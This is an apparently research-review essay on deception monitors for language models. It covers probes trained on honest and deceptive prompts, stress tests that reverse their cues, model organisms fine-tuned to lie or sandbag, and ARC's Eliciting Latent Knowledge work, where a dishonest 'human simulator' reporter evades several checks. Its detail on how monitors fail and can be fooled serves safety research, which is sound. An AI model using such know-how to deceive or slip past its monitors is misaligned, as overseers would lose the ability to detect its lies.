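Take a monitor that reads two features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The first, $s$, is a true signal of deception that matches the label in 90% of training examples. The second, $c$, is a style cue that matches it in 99%. Half the examples are deceptive, and within each class the two features are independent. The log-odds of deception are then

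$$\ln\frac{P(\text{deceptive}\mid s,c)}{P(\text{honest}\mid s,c)} = s\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + c\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 2.2\,s + 4.6\,c$$

Logistic regression finds these weights if it has enough data. The cue has the larger weight, so it always determines the monitor's classification, even when the signal disagrees. The signal affects only the monitor's confidence. The odds are 891 to 1 when the two features agree and 11 to 1 when they don't. The monitor is right 99% of the time, both in training and on held-out examples from the same source.

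If the monitor is then used where style is unrelated to deception, its verdict still matches the style cue, so accuracy falls to 50%, though the true signal alone would give 90%. AUROC falls less, from 0.998 to 0.70, because the true signal still ranks cases that share a style. If the cue instead points the wrong way 99% of the time, AUROC drops to 0.02.

Capacity makes no difference here because both features are linear and the best score is a weighted sum of them, so a linear probe and a large network would learn the same function. More examples from the same source only make the estimates of the weights more precise. The usual penalty on large weights narrows the gap between the two weights, but the cue's weight stays larger at any penalty strength.

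Restricting a monitor to linear functions helps if the deception signal is linear and the surface cue is not, but hurts in the opposite case. If the deception signal is the product of belief and assertion, for example, a linear probe could use only the style cue. There is no general reason to expect style or topic to be harder to detect than deception, and they may well be easier.

Changing the training data works better, but the developer has to know which cue to alter. If the developer randomizes style in more than about 18% of the examples, style matches the label less than 90% of the time and the true signal gets the larger weight. Reversing style in about 9% of the examples has the same effect.

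### The Apollo Research probe

The best-known deception probe, the one whose threshold needed correcting, was published in 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It is a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe's very simple training data. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". After each prompt, the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's answer, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The probe learns to tell which of the two prompts preceded the statement.

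The training data leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. This is meant to make the probe detect the model's intention instead of the content. But the label then records only whether the model was told to be honest or deceptive, and none of the training answers has to be a lie. Any difference between the two conditions can predict the label, including that the model told to be deceptive is playing a villain.

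The probe nevertheless did well on quite different material, with an AUROC above 0.96 in tests where the model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on an evaluation). Its recall on a set of role-playing scenarios was at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate, but fell to 73.2% after correction.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, traced the difference to how the released code handled tokens. The method as described averages the probe's scores over the tokens of each answer, then sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the harmless answers and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. This threshold was too low, so the higher recall came with a false positive rate above 1%. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

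A worse problem is that the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction when Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt it on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to omit or downplay information, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

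Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that role-play, villainous personas, high-stakes vocabulary and negative sentiment can trigger probes of this kind. They also note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge their own probes can detect the topic of deception rather than deception itself.

### How much depends on the instructions

To measure which choices matter when building such a probe, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens they averaged over. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend partly on how widely each factor varied, and the Gemma experiment included only three layers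 but dozens of instruction pairs. Still, probes of the same form and size differed greatly in AUROC because of a sentence or two in their training prompts.

Changing the facts hardly affects the probes, which shows that the instructions determine what the probes pick up. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent, but that doesn't quite follow, because a probe that had learned to recognise role-play would be affected just as little by whether the facts concerned whales or history.

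They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research's instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single alternative, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

On one dataset, in which models under pressure contradict facts they know, the original instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance. Instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697.

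The last row of the table is optimistic because it uses the test data to pick each winner. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between the probes are partly real. But when Cooney and colleagues tried a more varied set of instructions from the same line of work, the median balanced accuracy across their models (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

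Linear probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So nearly every dataset had a linear boundary between the classes, but the instruction-trained probes had found a different one. These scores don't show that the probes detect deception, because a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can use any cue specific to that dataset.

### Reversing the cues

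A researcher can find out which feature a probe relies on by building a test in which the truth and the suspected cue imply opposite labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does this for several published linear probes. It starts with 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*, who deny basic facts. Models answer about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant.

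In this form the test is too easy because every falsehood follows a persona prompt and every truth follows the assistant's prompt. A probe could score well by distinguishing the prompts, without using the answers. The researchers therefore also tested both answers after the persona prompt, and the Apollo Research probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

A further test sets truth against obedience. The model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer arrives in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so the false answer is the one that follows the formatting instruction. These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B:

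| What the probe learned from | Persona and assistant prompts | Persona prompt only | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Apollo Research) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

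Scores this far below 0.5 mean that a probe ranks the answers backwards, as the two-feature monitor does when its cue reverses. The third probe in the table has the worst score in the last column, even though it had by far the most training data (129,776 responses) and its developers had made sure that the label could not be predicted from the prompt alone. In its training data, truthful answers repeat information from the prompt and dishonest ones contradict it, so agreement with the prompt predicts the label perfectly.

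The study's own probe, in the last row, is also a logistic regression, so better training data fixed the problem without extra capacity. A third of its training examples include an instruction to answer incorrectly, and the researchers supply both a false answer that follows the instruction and a true answer that disobeys it. This separates truth from obedience, and also from likelihood, because the model gives more than 99% of its probability to the false answer.

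The perfect score in the last column is expected because the researchers designed the training data around that cue. The persona results are better evidence, although truth and obedience are opposed there too. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for specific cues, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

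Whether some of these results are failures depends on what counts as a lie. The study takes the ordinary assistant's belief as the standard, so a flat-earther persona lies when it says the Earth is flat. If the prompt changes what the model believes, as Smith and colleagues think can happen, a probe that follows the persona is reading the belief correctly. This argument doesn't apply to the arithmetic test, where nothing in the prompt suggests that 7+6 is 11.

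### Style, authorship and text

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested linear probes on four Gemma 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the same kind of material appeared in eight different styles. Adding some styles to the training data restored the mean AUROC on unseen styles to 0.979–0.983. The probes had seemed more fragile on larger models, but the paper attributes this to narrow training data because performance recovered at both 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

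This is close to a real case of the two-feature example. The signal was already present and linear, and the probe gave it enough weight once style stopped predicting the label. But training on more styles may not help with a new kind of deception. The study also found that probes transferred poorly between domains, and that a poor choice of layer did not explain why.

The study rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, because probes limited to one dimension reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while those with five or more recovered the signal. But a linear probe also computes its score by projecting onto one direction, and on clean data that direction was nearly perfect. The weaker result must come from how the study chose the one dimension, so it is not evidence that a monitor needs to be nonlinear.

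A detector can also score well by recognizing which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested black-box detectors that classify numerical summaries of text. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. They could also tell two models apart when both were being honest. Checking whether a detector separates honest texts from different models takes little effort, and there is no obvious reason to limit the check to black-box detectors.

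White-box probes also rely on text. In tests on sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removed the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, and the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting. The drop suggests that these probes partly relied on evidence a text monitor could have read. It does not prove that they had learned something false, because removing evidence makes the task harder for any monitor.

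*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found that the directions a probe weighted heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training source, whereas the directions that transferred encoded the same contrast more abstractly. The researchers had a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples on each direction and judge whether that direction was likely to transfer. Restricting a probe to the most promising directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable selection on an insider-trading test and 25% on a sandbagging test. So restricting a probe can help against surface correlates if the restriction depends on what the directions mean. Limits on the number of parameters or the form of the function don't take that meaning into account.

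### Model organisms that know they are lying

All of these tests need correct labels, and deception datasets often lack them. One benchmark tells the model that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and counts a wrong answer as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama-3.3-70B's answers, and it disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest cases. Smith and colleagues found that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then said it had done so on purpose, so it was not really trying to deceive.

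The scenarios may also look artificial. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro system prompts from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, and asked what job the person who wrote them probably had. It often answered AI safety researcher or engineer, but rarely did so for prompts from real users. If the deceptive examples in a training set look like tests and the honest ones don't, a probe can learn to recognise tests instead of deception.

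Training a model to say false things does not necessarily make it lie either, since it may believe what it says or answer automatically. Developers of several existing model organisms checked only that the behaviour appeared. One team wrote that its sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If a detector does not flag such a model, nobody can tell whether the detector has failed.

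Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms to avoid this ambiguity. They cover seven hidden behaviours on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One believes that the user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong, but only in English. To train each one, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt, had a second model tidy these, and fine-tuned the first model on the results without the prompt.

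They checked the beliefs in two ways. First, they discarded every response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the models had trained on written reasoning and might have been reciting it, so the second check used new questions in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, when the user asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", the model must choose a masculine or feminine ending. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of such cases on the older Qwen version and 78% on the newer one. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. These rates need not reach 100%, because a model can give a reasonable answer without using the belief.

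They compared three detectors that use activations or output probabilities against a judge that reads the model's reasoning. The "Did you lie?" probe uses the activation where the model answers that question. The third detector classifies the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. For comparison, they had the original Qwen models lie about trivia under a wide range of prompts.

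| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 (0.5 is chance). But the Apollo Research method still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75. Much of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary harmless answers. The two-feature monitor likewise had chance accuracy but an AUROC of 0.70.

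Fine-tuning only partly explains these failures. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its system prompt instead of training it in. The Apollo Research method still had a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and the unrelated-questions method reached 0.51, so neither works on this kind of lie, whether trained or prompted. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning does seem to have caused its failure on the trained one.

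Having higher-capacity detectors to choose from did not prevent the drop. The researchers chose among a difference of means, logistic regression and a small neural network, using a validation set of prompted lies. Results on prompted lies cannot show which of the three would work on trained lies. The researchers think probes that read several layers are worth trying, partly because their best single-layer detector on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models, reached only 0.91 even on prompted lies.

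The judge was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole transcript, including the written reasoning. It did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The first belief check favoured it heavily, because every lie in the test had to come with reasoning that revealed the model's belief. On prompted lies by Llama-3.3-70B, which writes no separate reasoning, the same judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo Research method scored 0.84.

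Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the bias and see no easy way to avoid it. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher must first establish what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Any test set built this way contains only lies that some method can catch. Smith and colleagues add that labels based on written reasoning count any deception missing from that reasoning as honest, so a monitor could score perfectly while detecting only deception that the model writes out.

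## Does penalising complexity favour the truthful monitor?

Nobody can label a deception that no method can catch, so a monitor for such cases has to learn from other, labelled cases and still report what the model knows. But the same training data also fit a monitor that reports what a labeller would have believed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a penalty on complexity, or on something similar, that would make training prefer the truthful monitor. Their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, was published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment.

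### The vault and the diamond

Their example is an AI that protects a diamond by running a vault full of sensors and actuators. It relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Predicting the footage correctly requires modelling the swap or tampering, so that information is somewhere in the predictor's internal state, even though the footage looks fine.

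To get at that information, the developer trains a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. At least two reporters fit all of those answers:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human concepts. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports where they are.
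- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

If the labellers are right, the two reporters agree on every training question and so have the same loss. They disagree about a theft that no human could notice, where the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

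The same ambiguity applies to a deception monitor, which can learn to flag either statements the model believes are false or statements a reviewer of the transcript would call lies.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works in the worst case, so they proposed a method and then looked for any coherent story, however unlikely, in which it fails. In most of these stories, both the predictor and the human reason with Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilities. Such a counterexample shows that a method can fail, but doesn't show that it usually does. The Alignment Research Center accepts that its approach may miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models.

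### A complexity penalty that changes sides

The simplest proposal adds a charge for the reporter's complexity to its training loss:

$$\text{loss on the answers} + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity of the reporter}$$

The translator ought to take less space than the simulator, because it only needs to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's state, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. The gap should be wider if the reporter answers only one question, because the simulator would still need most of the human model.

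But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Their predictor tracks every cell, whereas people see only coarse counts and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. The translator has to store each object's exact cell pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the length of the rules people use for how objects behave grows more slowly.

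Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes 50 million bits to describe, regardless of the predictor's size, and that the translator's description is 0.1% as long as the predictor's.

| Predictor (bits) | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | 50 million | Translator |
| 50 billion | 50 million | 50 million | Tie |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 50 million | Simulator |

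Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so a penalty of any positive strength $\lambda$ favours the shorter one.

A hard cap does no better, because above the crossover point any cap that admits the translator also admits the simulator. For the smallest predictor, a cap of 10 million bits admits the translator and excludes the simulator, as intended. For the largest, the same cap excludes both, and a cap of 100 million bits admits only the simulator. Admitting the translator requires a cap of more than a billion bits, which also admits the simulator.

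Christiano and colleagues concede that their physical examples are unrealistic and that the translator could not grow forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But in 2021 they thought it plausible that translation was already quite complex for existing models.

### Charging for computation time

Limiting a reporter's computation differs from limiting its length, because a reporter can be short and slow, or long and fast. For a monitor, a limit on computation would restrict the work done on each case but not the number of parameters. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator looks up something the predictor has already computed.

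The earlier objection seems to apply again, since even a lookup may involve a great many variables if the predictor has ten trillion of them. But the simulator's running time need not be fixed, because exact inference in a realistic model of the world is intractable. A person who thinks for longer can draw better conclusions from the same footage, so a simulator can always use more time to get closer to the best human answers. The translator can save time by reusing the predictor's inference, and it may save more as the predictor grows. This is why Christiano and colleagues thought computation time offered "much more hope" than complexity.

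The counterexample is a training set whose questions are too easy. If a modest amount of reasoning answers them all correctly, the simulator again needs only a fixed amount of computation, which is less than the translator needs when the predictor is large enough. Adding hard questions helps only if the translator can answer them. An encrypted message, for example, could be unreadable to both. Nobody had a dataset that required the simulator to do a lot of computation on problems the predictor had already solved, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule one out.

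They would also have accepted a reporter that was not perfectly honest. If the simplest reporter contained the translator, a developer might be able to extract that part.

### Three further penalties

The two reporters also differ in what they read. The simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can use earlier variables. One proposal therefore penalises a reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads, as well as for its own computation. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and hides the theft behind a painted screen, which later rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rip.

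This fails if the thief rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it is not yet determined whether the thief will steal it. A reporter that saves computation by stopping at the first sufficient argument, whether about the diamond or about what people will believe, will answer that the diamond is safe.

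A further proposal penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. The translator is specific to one predictor, so rearranging that predictor's variables turns its answers into gibberish. The simulator only has to find the footage, so it would still work after most rearrangements. But a bad reporter can memorise its predictor's structure, spot-check it before each answer, and output nonsense if anything has changed, so that it too works with exactly one predictor. Memorising makes the reporter more complex, so a complexity penalty helps if the predictor is complicated, but a predictor built on a few physical laws can have an enormous number of variables and still have a short description.

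The last proposal checks answers across many inputs. Suppose that the vault stops 1% of thefts and that 1% of action sequences happen to tamper with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. One harmless-looking action, repeated access to a certain memory location, raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor has learned this, but people still estimate 1%. After this action the diamond looks safe about half the time. In those cases the simulator gives the answers a person would give, treating tampering and a successful defence as equally likely. Across all inputs with this action, it therefore reports each about 25% of the time and almost never both together, whereas independent events with those frequencies would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, without this artificial negative correlation.

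A bad reporter can start from the simulator's answers, look for suspicious correlations and adjust its story to remove them. This requires knowing where human beliefs are wrong. A model twice the size of the human one might reveal enough of these errors, and the resources it needs don't depend on the full predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight. If the checks use randomly chosen inputs, a dishonest reporter has to keep its story consistent across an exponentially large number of situations, and telling the truth might be the least demanding way to do that.

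### What the 2022 prizes added

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal needed an idea that survived every counterexample already on the list, so each winning family of proposals led to a new counterexample or a harder version of an old one.

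| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI reconstruct the predictor's state | The reporter hides information in answers that people cannot check |
| Require similar predictor states to give similar answers | A predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning |
| Limit how many activations the reporter reads | Fewer activations may settle what people will believe than what is true |
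| Compress the predictor's state but keep the answers to many questions | Simulating the human gives a very short encoding, because it discards whatever people would not understand |
| Edit the state until one answer changes, then check the other answers | The reporter detects the edit and reads it as an instruction about which story to tell |

These counterexamples vary in strength. Simulating a human to compress the predictor's state might take too much computation. ARC expected the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

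Another proposal addresses the crossover in the invented numbers. A developer could train a series of reporters alongside a gradually growing predictor and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. If the predictor grows by 1% at a time, extending the translator for a trillion-bit predictor takes about 10 million bits, while replacing it with the simulator takes 50 million. A reporter that starts out honest would therefore stay honest, even though the simulator is far shorter overall.

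This stops working if the predictor acquires a second, quite different way of predicting the world. The translator then needs a whole new dictionary at once, and simulating a human may be simpler for that part. As a result, the reporter's honesty could depend on how the predictor happens to store a fact. A developer who updates a monitor throughout a model's training can therefore benefit from small steps, but they guarantee nothing if the model's internal representation changes abruptly.

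The contest also drew proposals to train a model on answers from increasingly careful judges, label each answer with the judge's quality, and then ask the model what a judge better than any in the data would answer. ARC objected that training does not determine how the model responds to a quality label it has never seen. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly conditions a model on a range of oversight quality to try to elicit what an ideal evaluator would say. It still uses the contrast between translator and simulator to describe the problem.

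The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly moved on from these penalties. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, it no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. It now tries to find mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does, and to use them to predict when that behaviour will change. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned in 2026 as executive director, gives this programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' labour obsolete.

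### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

None of this shows which reporter ordinary training finds in a real language model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test for this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The fine-tuned models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a systematic error when "Bob" appears. For instance, in addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is the capital of its region, Bob says yes if it is the region's largest city.

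The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's questions only. For Alice, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to detect either one, which is the same kind of ambiguity as in the vault example. Bob's questions distinguish the two. In the most demanding test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

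The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79. For comparison, a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts reached 0.87 on her hard questions, and one trained on Bob's answers in his own contexts reached 0.53 when scored against the truth. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap:

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

Mallen and colleagues report 75%, calculated from unrounded values. The share ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on review sentiment. It is meaningless for capitals and book authors, because the models barely learned Bob's errors, leaving almost no gap to recover. The share tended to be larger in more capable base models.

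This best probe was a logistic regression that took as input a pair of activations, one from after each possible answer. An ordinary logistic regression recovered 68% and a difference of means 69%. Two other methods find a direction without labels, by searching for one along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. They recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, even though working without labels was supposed to be their advantage.

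A linear probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's own questions reached 0.86 on new ones, almost the same as for Alice, so the remaining gap did not come from missing information. A good linear boundary existed in Bob's contexts, but probes trained on Alice's easy questions found a somewhat different one. Raising the probes' capacity would not have provided a basis for choosing between the two boundaries.

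Limiting capacity did not ensure that the probes tracked the truth either. All of them were linear, but they sometimes followed the model's output instead when they read the later layers. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieved at least 95% of its best improvement over chance on the training distribution. This resembles the penalty on late-computed variables, and it worked fairly well here.

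The results are encouraging for small models that were fine-tuned to have a fault. Mallen and colleagues made most of these models by low-rank fine-tuning, which changes the weights very little and may leave the original knowledge easy to find. When they changed all the weights, the average recovery across probes fell only from 56% to 53%. They also had some success with anomaly detectors, which look for unusual activations instead of the truth. But Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found no detector that was effective across all models and tasks.

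### Later tests

Later work confirms that probes can generalise beyond their training questions, but also finds that they fail badly under some conditions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalised reasonably well with limited supervision. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual datasets make such results look too good, because truth tends to be the most prominent feature in them.

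The study tested methods that learn from easy questions or without labels, on data with a more prominent rival feature. In one test, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, while a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. With political statements, nearly every method followed the speaker's leaning more closely than the facts, even when the question was about the facts.

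In one better result, a linear probe trained only on comparisons of numbers ranked safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The AUROC was 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

The rule about early layers can also select a probe that fails on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and got near-perfect scores from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the same facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms. The rule of Mallen and colleagues uses only performance on the training distribution, so it would have selected one of the layers that fail.

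*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) presents the most serious challenge to the idea that a model represents truth independently of context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that declare an "opposite day" in its training data so that the probe could not simply learn which answer the model would give. They then replayed conversations in which an AI claims to be conscious, or describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still classified answers to general science questions correctly, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

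When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The reversal appeared as soon as the probe could detect factuality, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers, so choosing an earlier layer would not have avoided it. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so results from small models, including Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, may not extrapolate to larger ones.

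Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs. If so, the probe follows what the character would assert, and a monitor built on the probe would miss a false claim made in character.

### What a cap can guarantee

A cap on capacity does provide one guarantee. If a monitor has to fit into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible monitors. Treating them all as candidates in the formula for searching over probe designs gives a margin of

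$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

for $n$ training examples. A monitor of 1,000 bits trained on 100,000 examples will, with 95% probability, have an error rate on new cases within 5.9 percentage points of its training error. This bound is pessimistic for realistic monitors. A linear probe with 5,121 weights stored at two bits each would get a margin of 19 points.

The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the training data, and on those cases the human simulator is as accurate as the translator. The guarantee would hold equally well for a monitor that fails on every deception people cannot recognise.

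A developer could use a cap to exclude the simulator only if they knew that the simulator needs more capacity than the translator. The invented numbers may overstate the simulator's size, because they are based on the assumption that the reporter has to supply its own model of human belief. A language model learns a great deal about what people believe, and Christiano and colleagues thought a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse such knowledge. The simulator might then need no more capacity than the translator, even if the predictor is small.

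Some evidence suggests that a single linear direction can carry information about what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate claims that people of a past era believed from claims that were false for that era. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to that of the study's truth probe, though the authors caution that the truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. If both properties are linear, a probe for what people believe and a probe for what is true have the same number of weights, so a limit on size cannot favour one over the other.

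A developer can still use data to choose between a truthful monitor and one that imitates a reviewer. The developer has to include cases in the training or test set where a typical reviewer would be wrong and the developer knows the truth, as Mallen and colleagues did with Bob. Such cases can rule out a monitor that imitates the typical reviewer, but not one that imitates a more careful reviewer, who would catch every deception in the test but miss those nobody has thought of.

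## Do larger probes detect deception better?

If training data determines whether a monitor tracks the truth, a larger probe trained on the same data should do little better on new kinds of lies. Two studies from 2026 come close to testing this, one with detectors trained on a thousand examples and the other with detectors trained on about 150,000. Training data mattered a great deal in both. In the study with the larger dataset, some larger probes outperformed smaller ones, mostly at low false-positive rates and on one monitored model in particular.

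### A thousand training examples

Moustafa and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open-weight models. In the first part, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the second, it denies knowing the user's gender, which it was fine-tuned to keep secret. The last two parts put the model in a harmful setting. In one, it picks a wrong answer to a question about weapons or hacking, and in the other, it denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

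These are the AUROCs on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, read two thirds of the way through the network. The last column also averages in an earlier layer.

| Detector | False self-description | Secret gender | Wrong answer | Denied knowledge | Average, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
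| Two-dimensional projection | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Repeated projection | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Ceiling probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

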